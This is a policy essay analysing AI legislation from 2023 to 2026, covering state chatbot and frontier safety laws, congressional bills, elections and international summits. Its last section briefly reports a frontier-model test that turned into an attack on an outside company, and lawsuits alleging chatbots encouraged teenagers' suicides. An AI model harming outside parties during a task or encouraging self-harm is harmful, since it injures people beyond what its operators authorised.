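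### Weak laws and strong ones

MultiState sorted the 144 state laws of 2025 by whom they bind, which is a crude but useful measure of strictness:

- 27 contained no mandate at all, such as a Mississippi law on an AI study task force
- 22 bound only public bodies
- 67 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by banning or penalizing particular uses
- 28 put specific mandates on private companies that develop or use AI

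Only about one law in five placed requirements on AI companies, and most of those were narrow, often limited to one profession or type of use. Just two, in California and New York, were frontier safety laws, which require developers of frontier models to write and share safety reports, among other duties.

For catastrophic risk, those two laws probably matter more than the other 142 together. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they can't easily avoid doing business in California or New York, so a duty there can change how they work everywhere. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and it went further by requiring yearly outside audits. A strategist who only counted state laws would have found 2026 slightly disappointing and missed the significance of these laws.

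Some AI laws loosen the rules. MultiState's definition includes "right to compute" laws, such as the one Montana passed in 2025, which limits how far the government may restrict people's use of computing resources, including AI tools. In 2026, Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protections of this kind across the states. Most trackers would count an act that weakens an older AI law as a new AI law. The yearly count could therefore keep reaching record highs while regulation weakens, though nothing suggests that such acts make up a large part of it.

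CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also sees state regulation expanding. In December 2026 it complained that nearly every state in session that year had introduced AI legislation, and it expects more in 2027. The association has an incentive to make the burden look heavy, but it would have had little reason to complain if interest in regulating AI had died away.

### Did the 118th Congress pass an AI law?

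Sources differ on whether Congress passed any AI law in 2023 and 2024, at the height of the surge, probably because some count only stand-alone AI acts while others include AI provisions in broader laws. The 118th Congress passed no major stand-alone statute to regulate AI, and it did not turn the reporting duty in Biden's executive order into law. But it did pass the annual defense authorization acts, which set military policy and contained sections on AI.

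Stanford HAI, which takes the wider approach, credits the United States with 25 AI-related federal laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country. It counts a large bill with many AI provisions once. The 2025 edition of its AI Index notes that members of Congress propose more AI bills than before but that the number passed "remains low". None of the bills passed set binding rules for frontier models.

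The 119th Congress did better on the narrow definition, even though it met during the supposed retreat. In May 2025 it enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours.

Bills in Congress are harder to follow over time than those in the states. MultiState counted 107 AI bills before Congress in 2024, but that covers only one of the 118th Congress's two years. For the 119th, American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists bills by name and shows that members of both parties are still writing them. A bill by the Republican Ted Cruz would require parental controls on chatbots, and one by the Democrat Cory Booker would fund prizes for AI research. Many others propose studies, reports or training programs, which would cost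 companies little even if the bills passed.

### Counts from other countries

Legislative attention to AI also kept growing abroad in the year after the surge. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries rose 21 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The figures stop before Trump's second term, so they can't show whether other countries followed the American reversal.

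Governments in the G20 had no AI laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025. South Korea passed 17 over the whole period, second only to the United States. Japan and France have about 10 each, and China has one.

The number of AI laws a country has passed is a poor measure of how much it regulates AI. China has only one law in the ranking, but its regulators have issued binding rules on AI without a new statute, including a 2025 requirement to label AI-generated content, and these aren't counted. The ranking also omits the European Union, although the EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries and is the most far-reaching AI law so far. It includes Japan's 2025 law, which mainly promotes AI research and use.

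## The turn towards child safety and companion chatbots

State legislatures kept passing AI laws after 2023, but on different subjects. In 2026 they were most active on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. By July, state legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on these chatbots and enacted 14, according to Brennen. Democrats had full control of six of the states that enacted them, and Republicans had full control of eight. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic, had passed such laws. Over the same two years, only three states passed frontier safety laws. Safety strategists would like to know whether concern for children helped those three laws pass, crowded out other frontier safety laws, or had little effect.

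### Deaths, lawsuits and hearings

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denies responsibility. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a girl in Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

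In September 2025, within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. Days later, Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. A House subcommittee held a hearing in November, mostly with clinicians and researchers. Hawley's panel has spent much of the current Congress on harms to children online, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). All this happened under the administration that had revoked Biden's order, so its dislike of AI rules evidently did not extend to rules protecting children.

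Birkland's theory of focusing events fits these deaths much better than it fits the release of ChatGPT. There were victims, parents who could testify, and a company to blame. Lawmakers also had the precedent of social media in mind. Blumenthal had said in 2023 that Congress acted too late on it, and James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, made the same comparison in 2026, recalling how companies "used our kids as guinea pigs".

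The chatbot laws respond mainly to deaths that became public in 2024 and 2025, so they are poor evidence that the alarm of 2023 lasted. They fit the view that recurring shocks drive AI governance. But legislators didn't choose the subject just because it was safer after Trump returned to office, since Garcia had filed her lawsuit two weeks before the election.

### What a typical law requires

New York's law, part of the state budget of May 2025, came first. California followed in October with SB 243. Most of the laws of 2026 build on these two, and a typical one requires the company that runs a chatbot to:

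- tell users that they are not talking to a human
- keep the chatbot from producing sexual content for minors
- respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, usually by directing the user to a crisis service

State chatbot laws vary in many ways. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours in long conversations. Some states also forbid chatbots to simulate romance with children. Oregon makes companies file yearly reports, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

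The definitions decide which companies have to comply. California's definition covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots, whatever their makers designed them for. McQue reports that Google has helped write state chatbot bills while seeking wording that would exempt some of its main products.

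Brennen found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental control. The gap between the parties on age has since narrowed. Colorado, which Democrats control, now requires companies to estimate users' ages. California will soon require them either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

Opponents of age checks think the checks do more harm than good. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media. Ambrose would prefer parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that companies will collect more personal data from everybody under a federal bill that penalizes them for misjudging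 who is a minor.

The parties also differ over who should be able to sue, though less clearly. In most bills the state attorney general enforces the rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). Washington and Oregon, both Democratic, also let individuals sue. According to IAPP, Oregon's law adds statutory damages, sums set by law that a victim can claim without proving the size of the loss. But Hawley, a Republican, wants more private lawsuits too. In November 2026 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing children's claims over online harm into private arbitration.

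Support for these laws is broad but not universal. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a companion-chatbot bill in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### From the ballot to Adam's Law

When Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a more restrictive bill, AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. A week later its supporters, led by Common Sense Media, filed a ballot measure that reused much of the text, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI backed a competing measure.

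In January 2026, OpenAI and child-safety advocates merged their California ballot proposals. The joint version kept independent audits but dropped the original's right for individuals to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other advocates objected that the measure would shield companies from accountability.

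The measure never went to voters. The legislature instead passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with 12 other bills on children's online safety. Most of its duties start in July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children may use, a company must assess the risks to them, including severe psychological harm, and write down how it will reduce those risks. It must also publish a child safety policy and turn off the chatbot's long-term memory for children by default. Minors will also face time limits (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

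The advocates who criticized the January deal got much of what they wanted. Adam's Law requires independent audits, sets fines of up to $15,000 for each intentional violation, and lets children who suffer actual harm sue, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. OpenAI supported it anyway, so its position in January was a bad guide to the strictest law it would accept in September. This is relevant to arguments about what regulation of frontier models was achievable.

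### Unanimous committees and no federal law

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or engage in sexual conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, a vote that eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026) presents as a rare exception to party conflict.

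Two months later the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that would require parental controls for chatbots, among many other things. It passed 267 to 117, with 11 votes more than the required two-thirds of those voting. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the vote as the first by the full House on children's online safety.

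The Senate wanted a stricter bill. Its Kids Online Safety Act would put a "duty of care" on social media platforms, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The House bill would require only "reasonable policies" against a different list of harms, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes critics who consider that too weak. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the version with the duty of care (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee also advanced three other proposals, some covering chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

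By mid-November, with weeks left in the session, no federal chatbot law had passed, and advocates were hoping to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill. The measure that senators had already added concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation on online platforms and isn't specifically about chatbots. Congress could not agree on a text even though child safety had sympathetic victims, unanimous committees and support from both parties, which is sobering for anyone who hoped for a federal frontier law in 2023 or 2024.

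### Data centers

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models, also drew political attention. Brennen writes that for about 15 years, state laws on them did little except grant tax breaks. States had passed 28 data-center laws by July 2026, only one more than by the same date in 2025, but the newer laws were more often restrictive, and Republican states passed restrictive laws too.

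Most of the new data center laws concern local effects. Oklahoma requires very large electricity users to pay the costs they cause, so that households don't. Idaho limited the water that data centers can use for cooling, and Washington removed a tax exemption on replacement equipment. Dozens of cities have paused construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, which the governor vetoed, and New York's legislature also passed one.

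A pause on building data centers could slow AI development somewhat, which some people worried about catastrophic risk would welcome. But it doesn't require developers to test their models or report accidents, and companies can build in another state.

### What the December 2025 order exempted

Trump's December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. It also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on certain subjects, including child safety and data-center infrastructure.

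The exemption only limits what the administration would ask Congress to override. It does not formally stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law. Brennen argues that it still worked as a signal, showing state legislators who wanted to act on AI which bills were least likely to bring a lawsuit or cost the state money. State legislation shifted towards those subjects in 2026.

States were already turning to child safety and chatbots before the order, though the timing suggests a connection. By then, California and New York had passed chatbot laws, Common Sense Media had filed its ballot measure, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act. Brennen accepts that both exempt subjects would probably have attracted attention without the order. Legislators also had another motive. An expert quoted by ABA Journal points out that they can pass targeted laws while Congress does nothing,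 and get good publicity for it.

There is little sign that the threat to broadband money decided which states passed AI laws in 2026, though the order may well have affected which subjects they chose. If the threat had deterred states, those with the most to lose should have passed the fewest laws. States that had passed an AI law by July had an average of $742 million in such funding, against $921 million for the rest, but California alone accounts for that difference. It joined the states with new laws in September, and counting it among them changes the averages to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for the rest.

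### What states enacted on catastrophic risk

Frontier safety laws had no exemption in the order, and states still passed one in 2026. The three laws share most of their duties:

- **California's SB 53**, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
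- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed that December, closely follows SB 53 in its final form but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois's SB 315**, passed in 2026, adds yearly audits by outside firms from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar efforts earlier but endorsed this one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a lobby group for startups.

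Connecticut took only one piece of this template, the protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI companies. Under SB 813, state-approved private bodies would certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill was specifically about catastrophic risk, but both are relevant to it because Illinois's audits will be worth little if the auditors are incompetent or afraid to lose a client. Virginia has ordered a study of a proposal much like SB 813.

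Broad AI laws did much worse. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems would have required companies to run risk management programs, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state first delayed the law. A federal lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined, then challenged it, and a court order paused enforcement. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people and disclose information, and that only the attorney general can enforce.

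Catastrophic risk was never a large part of state AI lawmaking, despite the attention it got in 2023. Nearly half of the state AI laws that MultiState counted in 2025 were about deepfakes, and only two were frontier safety laws. States enacted no frontier safety laws in 2023 or 2024, and the one major attempt, SB 1047, was vetoed.

### Did child safety displace catastrophic risk?

Engine comes closest to saying that narrow laws replaced broad ones. It describes a retreat from broad frameworks, with narrower rules on particular products "in their place" and chatbots as the new "center of gravity". Colorado is its best example, because the state gutted its broad law and passed a chatbot law in the same year. The midyear count from Brennen's center at New York University is consistent with this account. Excluding chatbot laws, it fell from about 120 in 2025 to 95 in 2026, though part of the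 drop occurred because some legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years.

The regulation that lost ground, however, was about discrimination. No state had a frontier safety law by July 2025, so the missing laws cannot include one. Engine itself describes frontier rules as converging on a shared template. California and New York passed the country's first companion-chatbot laws and its first frontier safety laws in the same year, which is hard to explain if the two issues compete for the same limited interest.

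Hawley and Blumenthal are the most prominent politicians to treat the two causes as linked. Besides the GUARD Act, they introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers of advanced AI to submit to federal testing. By September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents this as an unusual moment of agreement between the parties. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, fought for the stricter children's bill and then released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

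The legal tools overlap too. Adam's Law requires pre-release risk assessments and independent audits, which is more than SB 53 requires of frontier developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate's children's bill also uses a duty of care. If companies get used to child-safety audits, they will find it harder to argue that audits for catastrophic risk are unworkable.

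It is less clear that child safety supplied these tools. SB 1047 already contained both outside audits and a duty of reasonable care in 2024, before any state had a companion-chatbot law, so child-safety laws may have borrowed them from frontier safety bills. Support for chatbot laws also hasn't led to votes for frontier safety laws. Eight Republican-run states passed chatbot laws in 2026, and none passed a frontier safety law. A coalition that helped with catastrophic risk should have produced at least one by now, although the administration's opposition to such laws makes this a harsh test.

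Brennen's review fits the third possibility, that chatbot regulation and frontier regulation run separately. It describes chatbots as a major initiative for both parties and frontier regulation as something that "blue states are slowly advancing", and it doesn't treat either as a cause of the other. This is the most convincing of the three possibilities for the states. A legislature that passes hundreds of laws a year can regulate chatbots in one bill and frontier models in another, and most legislatures that regulated chatbots showed no interest in regulating frontier models.

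Congress passes few technology laws and tends to bundle them, so it can end up trading one subject for another where California's legislature can pursue both. In June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. That same month the House passed a children's bill that lets states go further, which shows that such a trade isn't necessary. But if Congress accepted the White House's terms and the final text did not exempt frontier safety laws, a child safety law could also preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

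## How much of the reversal one election explains

People who see 2023 as a lasting shift can treat the American reversal as an accident. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention to AI governance rose in 2023 and stayed higher.
2. The 2024 election gave the federal government to people who opposed the previous administration's AI policy.
3. The federal reversal happened because of that change of control.
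4. The reversal is therefore poor evidence about the underlying demand for AI rules.

The argument also assumes that voters didn't choose Trump because of AI, which seems safe. AI was far more prominent by October 2026, but even then only 35 percent of people polled by the Associated Press and the research group NORC named it among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

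The record number of state AI laws in 2025 is the best evidence that attention stayed higher, although recurring shocks could also explain the number.

### What Harris would have kept

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, too soon for fading interest to be the reason. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. Harris had announced the American safety institute in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. Had she won, the requirement to report on frontier models would almost certainly have survived, and the institute would probably have kept its name.

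The election was also close. Trump won the popular vote and all seven swing states, but his popular-vote margin was only about 1.5 percentage points (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Harris would have won if about 115,000 Trump voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had chosen her instead. Biden's order could easily have stayed in force without any change in public opinion on AI.

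Blaming one election is a little misleading, though. Within nine months of Biden signing his executive order on AI, the Republican Party had promised to repeal it. An order that only one party supports is likely to last only until that party loses the White House, so the 2024 election may have affected when the order ended more than whether it did.

The election also doesn't explain why Congress didn't write the reporting duty into law while Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans then won both chambers, so Harris would probably have found it even harder to get a law passed as president. California's Democratic governor had vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the election. If Harris had won, the executive order would most likely have survived, and Congress would still not have passed a law.

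### From Bletchley to Seoul to Paris

International summits had begun to move away from catastrophic risk before Trump's victory. The Bletchley summit was called the AI Safety Summit, but its successor in May 2024 was called the AI Seoul Summit, and the leaders' declaration there put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. Sixteen companies still promised at Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks from their frontier models. Kraus found a similar shift in G7 documents, which heavily emphasized risk in 2023, mixed risks and opportunities in 2024, and focused mostly on opportunities in 2025.

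France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. It had started planning the event well before the US election, so Trump can't have been responsible for the original shift in emphasis away from safety. His vice president, JD Vance, made the shift much more obvious by telling the summit "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" and criticizing "hand-wringing" on the subject.

The American and British refusals to sign the Paris declaration are weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than they seem. The declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI and contained little about catastrophic risk. The British government complained that it was too vague on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security, a complaint a safety advocate might also have made. China was among the roughly 60 signatories, and signing did not commit any of them to regulate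 frontier models.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, gives the shift from Bletchley to Paris as the main example of changing political interest. Whittlestone lists changes of government as only one possible cause, alongside competing priorities and a stronger sense that countries were racing each other. On this view, such ups and downs are inevitable, which is closer to a pattern of recurring shocks than to a lasting shift hidden by an election.

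### Britain, France and the European Union

Britain, France and the European Union provide a rough test of how much Trump's election explains, because American voters didn't choose their governments. In Britain, the Labour Party won power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it then kept delaying its AI bill while publishing an AI Opportunities Action Plan. France had the same president throughout, and it turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's victory. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of Mistral, had warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. The European Commission also kept its president. In the first half of 2025 it withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a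 pause in applying the AI Act. But the act remained law, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

Trump may have influenced what Britain and the EU did in 2025. His administration lobbied against the AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, and Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington had a reason to avoid the subject. None of this can explain France's turn, which came earlier, in 2023. Kraus's other explanations are industry lobbying, growing evidence that AI was profitable and militarily useful, and fear of falling behind the United States and China.

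Some retreat would therefore probably have happened under Harris too. It would have been milder, judging by Europe, where governments delayed or withdrew proposals but kept the main statute. Of these governments, only the United States canceled binding duties on frontier developers that were already in force, and only there had opponents of those duties just taken office. The election explains that difference well, though part of it is that an executive order is easier to cancel than a statute.

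### The 99 to 1 vote

Republicans in Congress were less hostile to AI regulation than the White House, at least at the state level. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from the budget bill, although the House had already passed the bill with the ban in it.

The margin exaggerates how united senators were. Brennen recounts that a group of Republican senators had proposed the moratorium. Since only one senator voted to keep it, nearly all of that group must have voted against their own proposal, presumably because they saw that they would lose. Other senators might have opposed the moratorium because they cared about states' rights, or about a state law protecting children or musicians, without wanting strict AI laws or having any interest in catastrophic risk.

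An attempt later that year to put a similar measure in the annual defense bill failed. That failure is in one way better evidence, because Congress passes the bill every year, Republicans controlled both chambers, and the White House wanted preemption. The president then issued an executive order, which he would not have needed if his party had shared his view of state AI laws.

Congress had nevertheless changed since the surge. In 2023 and 2024 members discussed what federal AI rules should contain, but in 2025 they spent much of their effort on whether states should be allowed to have their own. The phrase "AI safety" had also become partisan. Some Republicans heard it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship. Democrats were not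 united either. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed Colorado's AI law in 2024, supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws a year later.

Ordinary voters were much less divided by party. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) observes that voters were less polarized on technology than on most subjects, and predicts that public concern will eventually force politicians to act. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively. It also reports that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

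### Party control and state laws

Party control is a poor predictor of whether a state passes any AI laws. By Brennen's count, 14 of the 23 states with a Republican "trifecta" (control of the governorship and both legislative chambers) had enacted at least one in 2026 by July, or about 61 percent, compared with 11 of the 16 states with a Democratic trifecta, or 69 percent.

Even that small gap may be due to legislative calendars. Three Republican states, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, had no regular session in 2026, and excluding them raises the Republican share to 14 of 20, or 70 percent. States with divided party control had the lowest share, though some legislatures were still in session in July.

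| Who controls the state | States with a new AI law by July 2026 | Same, without states that had no regular session | Companion-chatbot laws by July 2026 | Frontier safety laws, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 14 of 23 (61%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 | 0 |
| Democrats | 11 of 16 (69%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 6 | 3 |
| Divided | 4 of 11 (36%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 | 0 |

The two parties are also legislating on more of the same subjects. Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI in 2026, and Nebraska and Connecticut both regulated software that adjusts prices automatically. But the parties are not working together more than before. About a third of enacted AI laws had sponsors from both parties in both 2025 and 2026, and counting only main sponsors, the share fell from 11 to 7 percent.

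Party matters much more for frontier safety laws, since Democrats control all three states that have one. Three cases are very few. If three of the 39 states with trifectas had passed such laws at random, the chance that all three would be Democratic is

(16 × 15 × 14) / (39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 6%.

California, New York and Illinois are also large states with big legislatures, and California has most of the leading AI companies. Still, the pattern fits the administration's steady opposition to state frontier laws, since Republican legislators have more reason than Democratic ones to respect that opposition.

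These findings only partly support the argument that the election hid a lasting demand for AI governance. Support for AI rules in general crosses party lines, so it could survive a change of president even if policy stops reflecting it. But support for rules on catastrophic risk has so far depended on Democrats holding office. If that continues, every change of party control will affect it, so there is less stable demand that an election could hide.

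### AI in the 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100, and the Associated Press estimated they would hold about 255 of the 435 House seats. They take control in January 2027.

AI mattered in the campaign, but it was a secondary issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) describes a pre-election survey in which about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. As many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and twice as many wanted it to lower the cost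 of living.

Voters' views on AI regulation are much clearer than how much weight they give it against other issues. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Politicians can ignore that view with little political risk if people vote based on prices and war.

Data centers were the AI issue that most clearly moved votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to them with helping to shape key races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the Democrat who won the state's Senate seat had called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such measures tend to appear where opponents have already organized, so national opinion is probably less lopsided.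 Quinnipiac found 72 percent opposed to an AI data center in their own community. People can object to a data center because of electricity bills or noise without worrying about catastrophic risk.

The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) goes further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, arguing that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that her party shouldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls show that voters want guardrails, but not that this is why Democrats won. At the time, Trump's approval rating was in the thirties, the country was at war with Iran, and voters' main complaint was prices.

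If the 2024 result was an accident as far as AI is concerned, so was the 2026 result, because voters in both years mostly decided on other issues. Both results still affected AI policy. The 2026 midterms give Democrats more power over AI policy, but they are only weak evidence that demand for rules on frontier models has grown.

### The veto and the next Congress

Democrats plan a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). They can pass bills in the House without any Republican votes, but in the Senate, 54 Democrats would need six Republicans to end debate on most bills. Trump can veto what passes, and Landers (2026) reports in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* that he has promised both to use that power and to work with Democrats.

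If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. Majorities of that size are possible on child safety, where the House reached two-thirds in June 2026. No frontier safety bill has had comparable support. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favor light regulation, since the administration would have to accept whatever became law.

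Democrats may also disagree among themselves. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described a split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules, and a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft.

The new majority will have some powers that Trump can't veto. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, points to its ability to investigate, negotiate over spending and block nominees. Congress can also protect state laws by refusing to preempt them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

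The House will be the clearest test of whether Republican control held back federal AI law. If Democrats with a majority of about 75 seats don't pass a frontier safety bill there, neither Trump nor the Senate's rules could explain the failure. That would be strong evidence against the claim that the election hid a strong demand for such laws. Passing one would be only modest evidence for the claim, because voting for a bill commits a party to little when it knows the president will veto it.

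The argument that the presidency is the obstacle would be more convincing if Democrats gave something up for frontier rules, for example by holding out for them in negotiations over spending or the defense bill. Republican votes for those rules would be even stronger evidence. If a frontier bill got 60 votes in the Senate and Trump vetoed it, the presidency would clearly be the obstacle. If Congress passed new rules on data centers and chatbots but neglected frontier models, the argument would hold for AI rules in general but not for the frontier rules that safety strategists care about most.

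Early results will be hard to interpret because the new Congress takes office during a period of renewed alarm about AI. If Democrats were still pushing a frontier AI bill after the alarm had faded, that would be better evidence of a lasting shift than a burst of lawmaking in 2027.

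## Whether attention returns when AI causes alarm

Frontier models alarmed Washington three times in 2026. In April a developer judged its own model too dangerous to release to the public, in July a test at another developer turned into an attack on an outside company, and in September employees of AI companies publicly warned of human extinction. Donald Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order, was still president. The year is therefore one of the best available tests of the passing shock reading, which predicts that a government hostile to AI governance will respond weakly to a new alarm.

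Even the administration responded, and members of both parties wrote stricter bills than Congress had seriously considered in 2025. But as of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive safety statute for frontier models.

### Mythos, a lighter order and export controls

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, saying its hacking ability made a public release too dangerous. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), from the personal newsletter Binary Breakaway, traces a later executive order to this decision. Mondaq (2026) also names new frontier models as the catalyst and calls the order a notable departure for the Trump administration.

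*Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump called off the first signing of the order hours before the ceremony and explained the next morning that such an order "gets in the way" of leading China. The lighter version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days, down from 90, to examine certain models before their release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Companies could choose whether to take part, and the order barred agencies from requiring licenses or advance approval.

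The order's firmest provisions applied to the government. Defense One (2026) reports that agencies had 30 days to secure military and other national-security networks and to issue a binding directive on civilian ones. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies, the government and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate, again voluntarily.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which restrict what US companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice, even though the order had disclaimed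 licensing. Biden's order did not let the government keep a model off the market.

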